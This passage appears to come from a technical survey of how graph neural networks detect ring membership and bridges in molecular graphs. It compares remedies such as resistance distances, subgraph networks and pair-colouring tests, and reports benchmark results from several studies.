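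The same paper proposes counting simple paths, which visit no node twice. Every simple path between the two ends of a bond, other than the bond itself, forms a ring with it, so a bond is a bridge exactly when there is no other simple path. The counts also give the number of rings of each length that contain the bond. The central bond of decalin has two other simple paths between its ends, each five bonds long, and therefore lies on two six-membered rings. The number of simple paths can grow exponentially with their length, so in practice the method needs a length limit and misses bonds that lie only on longer rings.

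### Bonds as resistors

Effective resistance detects rings of any length with one number per bond. Treat every bond as a resistor of one ohm and measure the resistance between the two ends of a bond. If the rest of the molecule connects these ends with resistance $r$, the two routes are in parallel and the total is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+1/r}=\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

$R$ is less than 1 for every finite $r$. If the bond is a bridge, the rest of the molecule doesn't connect its two atoms, and $R$ is 1. An edge is therefore a bridge exactly when its effective resistance is 1.

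In decalin, two other five-bond routes connect the ends of the central bond, so its resistance is $R=1/(1+1/5+1/5)=5/7$. The resistance of a bond also equals the fraction of all spanning trees that contain it. Decalin has 35 spanning trees, 25 of which contain the central bond, and $25/35=5/7$. The central bond in bicyclopentyl is a bridge, so it belongs to every spanning tree and has $R=1$.

A bond on a ring of length $k$ has a resistance of at most $1-1/k$, while a bond outside any ring has a resistance of 1. The bound is 0.83 for a six-membered ring and 0.97 for a 30-membered ring, so a network needs more precision to recognise long rings.

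To compute the resistances, let $L$ be the Laplacian matrix of a connected graph, which has the degrees on its diagonal and $-1$ for every edge. Zhang and colleagues, in their analysis of bridges and cut vertices, prove the formula

$$R_{ij}=M_{ii}+M_{jj}-2M_{ij},\qquad M=\Big(L+\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, which is small for a molecule but large for a social network. The resistance is also linked to random walks, because $2mR_{ij}$ is the average number of steps a walk takes to go from $i$ to $j$ and back. Between the two central atoms this is 22 steps in bicyclopentyl and about 15.7 in decalin, where the walk has other routes.

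Resistances do not distinguish every pair of graphs. In the 4×4 rook's graph, the nodes are the squares of a 4×4 board, and an edge joins two squares in the same row or column. The Shrikhande graph also has 16 nodes of degree 6. Every edge in both graphs has resistance 15/48, so adding resistances to the edge inputs does not help message passing distinguish the two graphs.

### Distances between all nodes

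Zhang and colleagues use distances differently. In their test, a node receives the colours of all nodes, each paired with its distance from the receiving node:

$$c_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(\{\!\!\{\,(d(v,u),\,c_u^{(t-1)}) : u\in V\,\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

Here $V$ is the set of all nodes, and $d$ can be the shortest-path distance, the resistance or both. The shortest-path distance between the ends of a bond is always 1, whether or not the bond is a bridge, but the distances to all the other atoms carry information about this. In decalin, an atom next to the central bond, such as atom 2, has 2, 3, 3 and 1 atoms at distances 1 to 4. In bicyclopentyl it has 2, 3, 2 and 2. Atom 1 has 3, 4 and 2 atoms at distances 1 to 3 in both molecules, so its colour is the same after the first round. In the second round, the colour it receives from atom 2 differs between the molecules, and so the colours at the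 ends of the central bond then differ too.

With shortest-path distances, the test finds every bridge. It also identifies every ring atom, because a node's final colour determines the colours of its neighbours. Resistance distances identify the cut vertices that shortest-path distances miss, so using both finds all bridges and cut vertices. Each layer takes time proportional to $n^2$, since every node receives a message from every other. Computing the shortest-path distances beforehand takes a further $n\cdot m$ steps.

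Shortest-path distances cannot distinguish some graphs. Each of the 20 atoms in dodecahedrane's carbon skeleton has 3, 6, 6, 3 and 1 atoms at distances 1 to 5. Each of the 20 nodes in the Desargues graph has the same counts, so the test gives all 40 nodes the same colour, even though dodecahedrane has five-membered rings and the Desargues graph has only rings of even length. Resistances distinguish the two graphs, because the resistance between nodes three steps apart is 16/15 in the carbon skeleton and 59/60 in the Desargues graph.

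### Attention over all nodes

A graph transformer is a network in which each node receives messages from all nodes, weighted by attention. Such a network might seem to avoid the limits of message passing because no node is out of reach. Without an encoding, the output for node $v$ is

$$y_v=\sum_{u\in V}\frac{\exp(q_v\cdot k_u)}{\sum_{w\in V}\exp(q_v\cdot k_w)}\;z_u,$$

where $q_v$, $k_u$ and $z_u$ are trainable linear functions of the nodes' own vectors. No edge appears in this formula. If the inputs contain only the elements, every carbon in every hydrocarbon with ten carbons gets the same output, whether the molecule contains rings or not. Such a network is weaker than ordinary message passing.

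Alternating attention with message passing does not help either. The attention step depends only on the node's embedding and the multiset of all embeddings, so it is a form of global readout, which cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add the distances to the attention weights. With $D$ for the table of distances, $X$ for the table of node vectors and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for trainable matrices, one attention head, of which a layer has several, computes

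$$Y=\Big[\phi_1(D)\odot\mathrm{softmax}\big(XW_Q(XW_K)^\top+\phi_2(D)\big)\Big]XW_V.$$

The functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ act on each distance separately, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. If $\phi_1$ is 1 at distance 1 and 0 elsewhere, a node receives messages only from its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues prove that this network can never separate more graphs than their colouring test, and that it separates the same graphs when it has suitable functions and enough heads and layers. The network's ability to find bridges therefore comes from the distances, and attention is a convenient way to process them in parallel.

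### Marking a node

The labelling trick marks pairs of nodes, but marking single nodes also works. Identity-aware networks mark the node whose embedding they compute, and subgraph networks mark each node in a separate copy of the graph.

Marking only the atom in question is not enough to decide ring membership. Plain message passing cannot tell the bridging CH₂ group of norbornane from the linking CH₂ group of dicyclopropylmethane, and marking the group's carbon does not help. In both molecules, the marked carbon has two neighbours, each bonded to it and to two unmarked carbons. Each of the other four carbons is bonded to one of these neighbours and to one other of the four. All colours therefore agree in every round, and the marked carbon gets the same embedding in both molecules, although it is on a ring only in norbornane. Its random-walk return probabilities also agree after any number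 of steps, and are 1/18 after five.

The marked copies for other atoms do contain the difference. If the mark is on a carbon of a triangle in dicyclopropylmethane, it can return in three steps, while norbornane has no three-membered ring. The network therefore has to pass information between copies. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues analyse, $c_i(v)$ is the colour of node $v$ in the copy where node $i$ has the mark, and $c(v)$ combines the colours of $v$ across all copies:

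$$c_i^{(t)}(v)=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_i^{(t-1)}(v),\{\!\!\{c_i^{(t-1)}(u)\}\!\!\},c^{(t-1)}(v),\{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u)\}\!\!\}\Big),\qquad c^{(t)}(v)=\mathrm{HASH}\big(\{\!\!\{c_i^{(t)}(v)\}\!\!\}\big).$$

The first two multisets run over the neighbours $u$ of $v$, and the last runs over all copies $i$. The combined colours identify every cut vertex and every bridge. Zhang and colleagues prove that these colours also determine the distances from a node to all others, which the distance network receives directly. The method needs more memory and time, with $n^2$ vectors to store and time proportional to $n(n+m)$ per layer.

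A network that gives each node a copy of only its surroundings in the graph, without marking the node, does not identify cut vertices. A network that marks each node in its own copy but never exchanges information between copies also does not identify them, if each node's embedding comes from the readout of its own copy. The norbornane example shows that this second network also fails on ring atoms.

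### Deleting a bond

A more direct test is to delete the bond between $u$ and $v$, mark $u$, and let every node take the maximum of its own value and its neighbours' values in each layer. If the bond is a bridge, the mark never reaches $v$. If the shortest ring through the bond has length $k$, the mark reaches $v$ after $k-1$ layers. With the central bond deleted, the mark arrives after five layers in decalin and never arrives in bicyclopentyl.

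This test works for every graph if the network has enough layers, and it also gives the length of the shortest ring through each bond. It needs one run per bond, so each layer takes time proportional to $m(n+m)$ over all runs. The depth-first search detects ring membership in a single pass, so bond deletion is mainly useful in a network that has to learn more than that.

### Small surroundings

A subgraph network can save computation by processing, for each node, only the nodes within $k$ steps and all edges among them. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025) study how large $k$ must be in *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks*. They prove that for $k=1$, these networks can approximate any continuous equivariant function on connected graphs with no ring longer than 3. For $k\ge2$, the same holds for graphs with no ring longer than $2k+1$, under an additional condition. The theorem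 assumes that the inner network can distinguish any two of these subgraphs.

Some limit on ring length is necessary. Such a network cannot distinguish two separate rings of $2k+2$ nodes from one ring of $4k+4$, because the $k$-hop subgraph around every node is a chain of $2k+1$ nodes in both. With $k=2$, it cannot distinguish two hexagons from a ring of twelve, though it can distinguish two pentagons from a ring of ten.

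The additional condition is restrictive because it requires any two different nodes at distance exactly $k$ from a third node to have different final colours. Isobutane fails it for $k=2$, since two of its methyl groups are two steps from the third and symmetric to each other. Chen, Zhang and Wang leave open whether the theorem needs this condition.

Their theorem covers all properties of a graph, and detecting ring membership requires much less. If an atom lies on a ring of length at most $2k+1$, every atom of that ring is within $k$ steps of it, so its subgraph contains the whole ring. If an atom is on no ring, its subgraph contains no ring through it. One layer is therefore enough, without the additional condition, if every ring atom lies on some ring of length at most $2k+1$.

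For decalin, $k=3$ is enough for membership, while the general theorem needs $k=5$ because the outline of the two hexagons is a ring of ten. This difference matters for real molecules. In the test set of ZINC, which contains 250,000 molecules in total, the longest ring most often has length 6, but Chen, Zhang and Wang found further peaks at 9 and 10, which come from fused rings. Atoms have few neighbours, so the subgraphs stay small and the total computation grows only linearly with the size of the molecule.

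A version that needs less computation receives only the distances and colours of the nodes within $k$ steps, not the edges among them. Chen, Zhang and Wang prove a similar theorem for this version, for rings up to length $2k-1$, under a stronger condition. Without that condition, it can fail for every $k$. For example, every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance 2 in both the triangular prism and $K_{3,3}$, which consists of two groups of three nodes with an edge between every two nodes from different groups, but only the prism has triangles.

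### Rings that exchange messages

A network can treat rings as units, as chemists do. In *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Cellular*, Bodnar, Frasca and colleagues (2021) give a vector to every atom, bond and ring up to a chosen size $k$, and call these objects cells. Bonds receive messages from their two atoms, and rings receive messages from their bonds. Atoms that share a bond also exchange messages that include the bond's vector, and bonds that share a ring exchange messages that include the ring's vector.

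A bond receives messages from the other bonds of any listed ring that contains it, so a bridge receives none. Bond vectors can therefore encode ring membership after one layer, and atom vectors can after two. Rings also shorten the distances inside the network, so three layers are enough to carry information between opposite atoms of a ring of any size.

The list usually includes only rings without chords, where a chord is an edge that connects two nodes of a ring but is not part of the ring. In naphthalene, this leaves out the ten-atom outline, whose chord is the shared bond. Every ring bond still appears in a listed ring, because the shortest ring through a bond cannot have a chord. A chord would split that ring into two shorter ones, and one of them would contain the bond.

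In the network that *Chordless Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes, each atom receives messages along chordless paths and from the other atoms of its chordless rings. The paper argues only briefly that the network is sensitive to bridges, but this follows from the list of chordless rings. Two neighbouring atoms are in the same chordless ring only if the bond between them is part of that ring, since it would otherwise be a chord. Leaving out rings with chords also reduces computation. In 1,000 graphs of film actors who appeared together, with 19.8 nodes on average, Pan and colleagues counted an average of 393 chordless rings per graph, out of an average of 5,641 rings per graph. Listing the chordless rings takes time proportional to their number times $n+m$.

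Ring cells have two limitations. The rings must be found before the first layer runs, so the network does not detect ring membership itself. The size limit $k$ also makes it fail on graphs that have only longer rings. Within that limit, the cells add much more than a ring-membership flag. Bodnar and colleagues prove that, when $k$ is at least 4, their test with chordless rings of up to $k$ nodes separates some graphs that the colouring of node pairs does not.

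Triangles are a special case that needs no ring search. *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (Liu, Yu and Ji, 2022) extends the GIN so that each node also receives a message from every edge between two of its neighbours. Such an edge exists only if the node is on a triangle. The extended network distinguishes dicyclopropylmethane from norbornane. On a graph without triangles, the extra term is zero and the network becomes a plain GIN, so it cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl. Each layer takes time proportional to $n(D+t)$, where $D$ is the largest degree and $t$ is the largest number of edges among one node's neighbours.

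A stronger test, from *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025), colours edges instead of nodes. Each round takes time proportional to $\alpha m$, where $\alpha$ is the arboricity, the smallest number of forests that together contain all edges. Arboricity is at most 3 for any graph that can be drawn without crossing edges, which includes most molecules.

### Colouring pairs of nodes

The higher-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman tests colour pairs or longer tuples of nodes. For pairs, the initial colour states whether the two nodes are equal, neighbours or neither. In the "folklore" form of the test, each round then computes

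$$c^{(t)}(u,v)=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(u,v),\ \{\!\!\{\,\big(c^{(t-1)}(u,w),\,c^{(t-1)}(w,v)\big) : w\in V\,\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

For every third node $w$, the pair $(u,v)$ receives the colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ together, which lets the update detect rings directly. Two neighbours in a triangle have a common neighbour, but two neighbours in a hexagon do not, so one round separates two triangles from a hexagon.

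Another form of the test collects the colours of $(u,w)$ in one multiset and those of $(w,v)$ in another. The pair's new colour then reflects how many neighbours $u$ and $v$ each have, but not whether they share any. This form distinguishes no more graphs than ordinary colour refinement. According to Yang, for $k\ge3$, the form with separate multisets on $k$ nodes has the same power as the folklore form on $k-1$. The test some papers call 2-FWL is therefore as powerful as the one others call 3-WL.

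Zhang and colleagues prove that the folklore pair test finds every bridge and every cut vertex. For bridges in a connected graph, effective resistance gives a short explanation. If the pair colours determine the entries of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, the next round determines the entries of their product, because

$$(XY)_{uv}=\sum_{w}X_{uw}Y_{wv}.$$

The inverse of a matrix is a combination of its powers, so repeated products yield the matrix $M$ in the resistance formula. After enough rounds, the colours determine the resistance of every bond, and thus whether it equals 1. This argument holds for rings of any length.

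### Why counting rings is harder

The pair test can count rings of each length up to 7, but not rings of length 8. The reason involves treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A graph has treewidth at most $k$ if one can build it by starting with $k$ nodes that are all neighbours, repeatedly adding a node with edges to $k$ existing nodes that are all neighbours of one another, and then deleting any unwanted nodes and edges. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and $K_4$, four nodes that are all neighbours, has treewidth 3.

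Dell, Grohe and Rattan proved in 2018 that two graphs get the same pair colours exactly when every graph of treewidth at most 2 has equally many homomorphisms into both. Rings have treewidth 2, and a homomorphism from a ring corresponds to a closed walk of the same length, so the pair test determines the number of closed walks of every length. But as with other patterns, the number of true rings also depends on the homomorphism counts of the smaller graphs made by merging nodes of the ring.

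The pair colours do not determine the count of $K_4$, and the shortest ring whose nodes can be merged to form $K_4$ has eight nodes. After merging, the ring becomes a closed walk along all six edges of $K_4$. A closed walk leaves each node as often as it arrives, so it uses an even number of edges at each node, counting repeats. Every node of $K_4$ has three edges, so the walk must repeat at least two edges and needs at least eight steps.

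For example, the pair test gives the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph the same colours, but the rook's graph contains eight copies of $K_4$, one for each row and column, and the Shrikhande graph contains none. Since $K_4$ is the only graph with treewidth above 2 that can be made by merging nodes of an eight-membered ring, the two graphs also have different numbers of eight-membered rings. Every edge in both graphs is on a ring, so the test's failure to count these rings does not affect ring membership.

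Yang separates these two graphs by running the folklore pair test on pairs of edges instead of pairs of nodes. One round of this test can count the copies of $K_4$ in any graph. Yang proves that the edge test is strictly more powerful than the node test on connected graphs other than the triangle and the star with three leaves. The edge test stores $m^2$ colours instead of $n^2$.

### Pairs at short distances

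The pair test stores $n^2$ vectors, and each round takes time proportional to $n^3$. A molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds requires 27,000 combinations per layer, compared with 64 messages in ordinary message passing. *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reduces storage and time by keeping only pairs of nodes at most $d$ steps apart.

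With $d=2$, three atoms of a hexagon that are two steps from each other form a closed loop of $2+2+2=6$ steps, so the network can still detect the ring. Zhou and colleagues prove that with $d=2$ it can count the rings of lengths 3 to 6 through each node, and with $d\ge3$ also those of length 7, which matches the full pair test. The restricted test is still weaker than the full one, and each increase in $d$ lets it separate more graphs. For $d=2$, a layer takes time proportional to $nD^4$ and stores about $nD^2$ vectors. In molecules, where $D$ rarely exceeds 4, both grow linearly with the number of atoms.

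The restriction reduces the test's power to detect ring membership more than its power to count short rings. The full pair test finds bridges however long the rings are, but the restricted one can close a ring only in three jumps of at most $d$ steps each. If all rings are longer than $3d$, three atoms within $d$ steps of each other always lie on a tree-shaped piece of the graph, so the colours depend only on the computation tree. For $d=2$, this affects two molecules with the formula C₁₄H₂₆, one with two seven-membered rings joined by a bond and the other with two eight-membered rings that share a bond. The network gives the joining bond and the shared bond the same answer with any number of layers.

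Designs that use only short distances can therefore run in linear time on molecules, but they miss long rings. The equivariant networks above that find every bridge without a precomputed answer take at least $n^2$ steps per layer. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open problem whether an equivariant network can solve the general task in less than quadratic time. Running a depth-first search before the first layer avoids the problem, because the search finds the bridges for the network.

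### Power and cost

The table compares the remedies on graphs with $n$ nodes, $m$ edges, largest degree $D$ and $r$ listed rings. Times are per layer and leave out constant factors. "All" means that a network using the remedy can decide ring membership on every graph of limited size if it has enough layers and suitable weights.

| Remedy | Rings it detects | Preparation | Time per layer | Vectors stored | Example of what it misses |
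|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring flag | All | $n+m$ | $n+m$ | $n$ | Cubane and cuneane |
| Return probabilities, $K$ steps | No guarantee; fails if all rings are longer than $K$ | $Knm$ | $n+m$ | $n$ | Long rings |
| Resistance of each edge | All | $n^3$ | $n+m$ | $n$ | Rook's and Shrikhande graphs |
| Shortest-path distances | All | $nm$ | $n^2$ | $n$ | Some cut vertices |
| Distances and resistances | All | $n^3$ | $n^2$ | $n$ | Rook's and Shrikhande graphs |
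| Attention without an encoding | None | None | $n^2$ | $n$ | All edges |
| Marked nodes with exchange | All | None | $n(n+m)$ | $n^2$ | Rook's and Shrikhande graphs |
| Deleting each edge | All | None | $m(n+m)$ | $n$ per run | Needs one run per edge |
| Subgraphs within $k$ steps | Up to length $2k+1$ | Extract subgraphs | $n$ × subgraph size | $n$ | Longer rings |
| Ring cells up to size $k$ | Up to length $k$ | List the rings | $n+m+rk^2$ | $n+m+r$ | Longer rings |
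| Folklore pair test | All | None | $n^3$ | $n^2$ | Number of eight-membered rings |
| Pair test, distance at most 2 | Up to length 6 | Find close pairs | $nD^4$ | $nD^2$ | Longer rings |

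## How trained networks perform on ring tasks

The theorems show that, for some ring questions, no set of weights gives the correct answer in every case, but they do not establish how often a trained network errs on real molecules. A 2025 benchmark allows a fairly direct comparison because it includes one ring question that message passing can answer and one that it cannot.

In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) built a benchmark to test methods that explain a network's predictions. They drew 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL and labelled them by fixed rules, so the labels contain no measurement error. Two of the tasks are to decide whether a molecule has more than four rings, which 30% do, and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms, which 5.5% do. They trained a GIN, a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which averages a node's neighbours with trainable weights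 that add up to one.

The table gives their macro-F1 scores out of 100. The F1 score for "yes" combines precision, the share of the network's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rare answer counts as much as the common one.

| Network | More than four rings | A ring of more than six atoms |
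|---|---|---|
| GIN | 99.5 | 70.0 |
| GCN | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| GAT | 79.9 | 63.6 |
| Always "no" | 41 | 49 |

### Counting rings and measuring them

Message passing can compute the ring count because the degrees of the atoms in a connected molecule determine its number of independent rings. Proszewska and colleagues removed solvents and counterions, so each example is one connected molecule.

A message-passing network that receives only each atom's element and which atoms are bonded cannot reliably determine ring size. It gives the same output for biphenyl, which has two six-membered rings, and heptalene, which has two seven-membered rings, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

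The theorem alone does not predict a macro-F1 of 70, because it forces an error only if both members of a look-alike pair occur in the data, and biphenyl is far more common in drug-like molecules than heptalene. But it does mean that the network cannot learn a rule for ring size that holds for every new molecule, only patterns that accompany large rings in the training set. Proszewska and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it remains an inference, though two of their other results fit it.

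One experiment tested the effect of more data by training GINs on datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 molecules. The networks were scored by weighted F1, in which each answer counts in proportion to its frequency. On the ring count, the score rose from 86.9 with 5,000 molecules to 99.6 with 25,000. On ring size, it rose only from 92.1 with 5,000 to 92.9 with 100,000, and a network that always answers "no" would score almost 92.

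Boron is even rarer than large rings, appearing in only 2.2% of the molecules, yet the GIN detected it with a macro-F1 of 99.5. The rarity of large rings therefore cannot fully explain the low score.

The GIN's accuracy on ring size was 92.4%, lower than the 94% a network would reach by always answering "no". This accuracy and the F1 scores imply that, among the 5,000 test molecules, the GIN found roughly 150 of the 280 with a large ring and wrongly flagged about 250 others.

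### The same tasks in two other studies

Two later studies trained networks on the same molecules. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, compared the three networks with their own design, SEAL. The only inputs were the atoms' elements, without any bond features, and they tuned the number of layers (two to four), the width and the training settings separately for each task. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trained a GIN with only 32 numbers per atom as a subject for their explanation method. Accuracy, in percent, is the measure that all three studies share:

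| Network | Study | More than four rings | A ring of more than six atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Proszewska and colleagues | 99.6 | 92.4 |
| GIN | Musiał and colleagues | 100 | 96 |
| GIN | Luo and colleagues | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| GCN | Proszewska and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| GCN | Musiał and colleagues | 98 | 93 |
| GAT | Proszewska and colleagues | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| GAT | Musiał and colleagues | 81 | 91 |
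| SEAL | Musiał and colleagues | 96 | 98 |
| Always "no" | – | 70 | 94 |

The GCN's results on the ring count differ most between studies. Musiał and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00, meaning it ranked practically every molecule with more than four rings above those with fewer. The contrast with another study's macro-F1 of 82.8 is partly due to the measure, because AUC depends only on the ranking and not on the classification threshold. But the accuracies also differ, at 98% and 85.5%, so the two GCNs must differ too. The reason is likely tuning, or possibly the readout. A mean readout, for instance, preserves the ratio of rings to atoms but not the number of rings.

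The GAT did poorly on the ring count in both studies, and the theory gives a specific reason. Its attention weights sum to one, so averaging identical neighbours gives the same result however many there are. If the only input features are the elements, a GAT gives every carbon in every hydrocarbon the same embedding. It therefore cannot distinguish dodecahedrane, which has 11 independent rings, from a chain of twenty carbons with none.

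Even so, the GAT beat the constant answer by 11 to 13 percentage points. In real molecules it can use indirect clues, such as size. According to Luo and colleagues, the average molecule in the benchmark has 34.6 atoms and 37.6 bonds, and therefore 4.0 independent rings. A molecule much larger than average is likely to have more than four, so a network that can estimate size will often be right without any information about rings.

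On ring size, Musiał and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for the GIN, 0.82 for the GCN and 0.75 for the GAT. Random guessing would score 0.5, so these networks pick up some information that correlates with large rings. SEAL reached 0.99.

The F1 scores of the GIN (0.96) and SEAL (0.85) cannot measure the same thing, so the GIN's higher score does not show that it did better. The GAT has an F1 of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.91. With that many errors and so few large rings, its F1 for "yes" could not exceed about 0.6, so the scores of the three standard networks must be averages over "yes" and "no". SEAL's F1 of 0.85, with an accuracy of 0.98, is consistent with an F1 for "yes" alone.

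### Cutting molecules at their rings

SEAL's advantage on ring size probably comes from its preprocessing. Before the first layer, a program cuts each molecule into fragments, separating side chains from rings and cutting the bonds that join two rings. The program has to identify ring bonds to do this, so the fragments SEAL receives already encode ring membership.

Each layer uses one set of weights for bonds within a fragment and another for the bonds that the program cut. Training penalises large weights for the cut bonds, which limits how much information passes between fragments. The network then adds up the atom embeddings in each fragment and uses the total to compute a single number, the fragment's contribution. The prediction is the sum of the contributions plus a constant.

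Biphenyl becomes two fragments of six carbons, while heptalene stays a single fragment of twelve, so SEAL can give them different answers. SEAL must still give dodecahedrane and decaprismane the same answer, because each forms one fragment and all their carbons have the same embedding. Yet dodecahedrane consists of five-membered rings, and decaprismane has a ten-membered ring at each end.

SEAL did slightly worse than the GIN on the ring count, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 1.00. This may be because SEAL's layers take the maximum over a node's neighbours, which discards the number of neighbours.

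### Local clues

A partly successful network may have learned to recognise families of molecules instead of ring sizes. For example, many drugs with a seven-membered ring are benzodiazepines, in which the ring contains two nitrogens and shares a bond with a benzene ring. A network can learn that arrangement of atoms without any information about whether the atoms form a closed ring. Proszewska and colleagues split their molecules at random, so the same family can appear in both the training and test sets. Placing each family entirely in one set or the other would show how much of the GIN's score depends on recognising families.

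To find which atoms the GIN's predictions depend on, they also computed each atom's exact Shapley value in 22 small molecules with a single seven-membered ring. An atom's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when that atom joins a random selection of the others. If the GIN's answer depended on the ring, the ring atoms should have the highest values. The AUC for ranking ring atoms above other atoms averaged 0.76 and was 0.54 in the worst case. For indole, a fixed pattern of nine atoms, it averaged 0.98. The GIN's answers about ring size thus depend partly on the ring and partly on atoms outside it, though 22 molecules is a small sample.

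Explanation methods that work on larger molecules gave similar results. Limiting the comparison to molecules the GIN had classified correctly barely changed their scores, and one of the better methods went from 0.77 to 0.79. As far as these methods can measure, the GIN's correct answers therefore depend only slightly more on the ring than its answers overall.

SEAL's results are harder to interpret. It separated molecules with and without large rings almost perfectly, but ranking atoms by their contributions picked out those in the large ring with an AUC of only 0.34, worse than chance. Musiał and colleagues point out that large rings are rare in the data and mostly occur within larger structures. SEAL also normalises each fragment's vector after summing over its atoms, which removes much of the information about how many atoms the fragment has. It may identify fragments with large rings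 by their mix of elements, but the experiments do not show whether it does.

### A test with matched pairs

An experiment could test whether a network detects ring size or relies on local clues by using pairs of molecules that match locally but differ in the correct answer. Bond swaps produce such pairs. A swap replaces two bonds $ab$ and $cd$ with $ad$ and $cb$. If $a$ and $c$ have the same colour after $r-1$ rounds of colour refinement, and so do $b$ and $d$, then the swap leaves every atom's colour unchanged for $r$ rounds. This is because each of the four atoms exchanges one neighbour for another that has the same colour through round $r-1$. A network with $r$ layers or fewer therefore cannot distinguish the two molecules.

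In the table below, the two molecules in each pair have the same numbers of atoms and rings, and the inputs contain only the elements.

| Largest ring has six atoms | Largest ring has seven atoms | Rounds in which the colours match |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylcyclohexane | Methylcycloheptane | 1 |
| Butylcyclohexane | Propylcycloheptane | 2 |
| Hexylcyclohexane | Pentylcycloheptane | 3 |
| Bicyclohexyl | Bicyclo[5.5.0]dodecane | All |

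Bicyclo[5.5.0]dodecane consists of two seven-membered rings that share a bond. A four-layer network can distinguish the molecules in each of the first three pairs but must produce the same output for both molecules in the last pair.

The experiment would train a network on ordinary molecules, as in the benchmark, and then apply bond swaps to the test molecules. It would keep only swaps that change the answer and leave a valid, connected molecule. The score would be the share of original and swapped pairs in which the network gives the higher rating to the molecule with the large ring, so guessing would give 50%. Always answering "no" would give no advantage, because each pair contains one "yes" and one "no".

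How the score changes with $r$ indicates what information a network uses. A network that relies on an atom's immediate surroundings would fall to 50% as soon as the swap preserves one or two rounds. One that uses everything its layers can reach would stay above 50% until $r$ equals its number of layers, where the theorem implies a score of 50%. A network that receives ring information beforehand could stay near 100% for every $r$.

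Swapped molecules may look unlike anything in the training set, which could lower the scores for reasons unrelated to ring size. A second group of swaps that leave the correct answer unchanged would control for this, because a network that recognises ring size should keep its prediction on them.

### Controlled tests on synthetic graphs

Earlier experiments used artificial graphs to remove some of the local clues. In 2020 Clément Vignac, Andreas Loukas and Pascal Frossard tested whether networks could tell if a graph contains a ring of four, six or eight nodes. Their design, structural message passing, gives each node a table with one row for every node in the graph, instead of a single vector. It was almost always right, while a GIN became less accurate as the graphs grew.

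In 2023, Yinan Huang and colleagues set a harder task: predicting how many rings of a given length pass through each node of a random graph. They measured the average error relative to the standard deviation of the counts, so 0 is perfect. Ordinary message passing had errors of about 0.35 for triangles, 0.27 for rings of four, 0.21 for rings of five and 0.16 for rings of six. Their own network, which marks a node and one of its neighbours at a time, had errors below 0.01 for all four lengths.

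Ordinary message passing also partly succeeds at counting rings without testing for them. The theory rules out exact counts for any of these lengths, but degrees alone give a fair estimate because a node with many neighbours, in a part of the graph with many edges, usually lies on more rings. The estimate may improve with ring length because longer rings pass through more nodes, so their number depends more on how many edges are nearby and less on whether particular pairs of neighbours are connected.

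BREC, a collection that Yanbo Wang and Muhan Zhang published in 2023, contains 400 pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate, so ordinary message-passing networks score zero on it. The best of the more expressive networks they compared, designed by Huang and colleagues, separated 281 pairs, or 70%. These scores do not measure how well a network detects ring membership, because many of BREC's harder pairs are regular graphs in which every node lies on a ring. A network can fail to separate such a pair and still classify every node correctly.

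### Molecules written as text

Language models usually receive a molecule as a SMILES string, which lists the atoms in the order of a walk through the molecule. When the walk leaves out a bond that would close a ring, the same digit is written after both of the bond's atoms. In cyclohexane, C1CCCCC1, the two 1s mark the bond between the first carbon and the last.

The ring-closure digits in SMILES work like the node identifiers that let a message-passing network find rings, but they mark only the bonds that close rings. Decalin is C1CCC2CCCCC2C1, and bicyclopentyl is C1CCCC1C1CCCC1. In decalin's string, the pair of 2s lies between the two 1s, so the rings overlap. In bicyclopentyl's string, the first pair of 1s closes before the second opens, so the bond between the two pairs is a bridge. The colour limit therefore does not apply to a model that reads SMILES, because the two strings differ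 in a way that determines the answer.

To use that information, the model must match each digit with its partner, which may be far away in the string, and keep track of digits reused after a ring closes. To find a ring's size, it must also count the atoms along the path and skip side chains, which SMILES puts in parentheses. A language model can get any of these steps wrong.

A language model that reads SMILES may also answer a ring question differently for two strings of the same molecule. One molecule has many valid strings, depending on where the walk through its atoms starts and which branch it takes first. Toluene, for instance, can be Cc1ccccc1 or c1ccc(C)cc1, where lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms. A message-passing network gives the same answer however the atoms are numbered, so its errors on look-alike molecules don't change with the numbering.

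## Whether the limit matters for predicting molecular properties

Chemists rarely train a network to find rings, because ordinary software does that almost instantly. They want to predict properties such as how well a compound dissolves, how long it survives in the liver, or whether it blocks a virus. Researchers disagree about how much a network's inability to detect rings reliably reduces its accuracy on these tasks.

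Some argue that the limit matters because six-membered rings such as benzene are common in organic molecules and many properties depend on them, so a network that cannot recognise a ring lacks a basic fact about its input. Chen and colleagues drew this conclusion from their counting theorems in 2020 and warned that some widely used networks may be unsuitable for certain scientific problems. Bodnar and colleagues argued similarly for their ring cells, noting that some properties depend on atoms at opposite sides of a ring.

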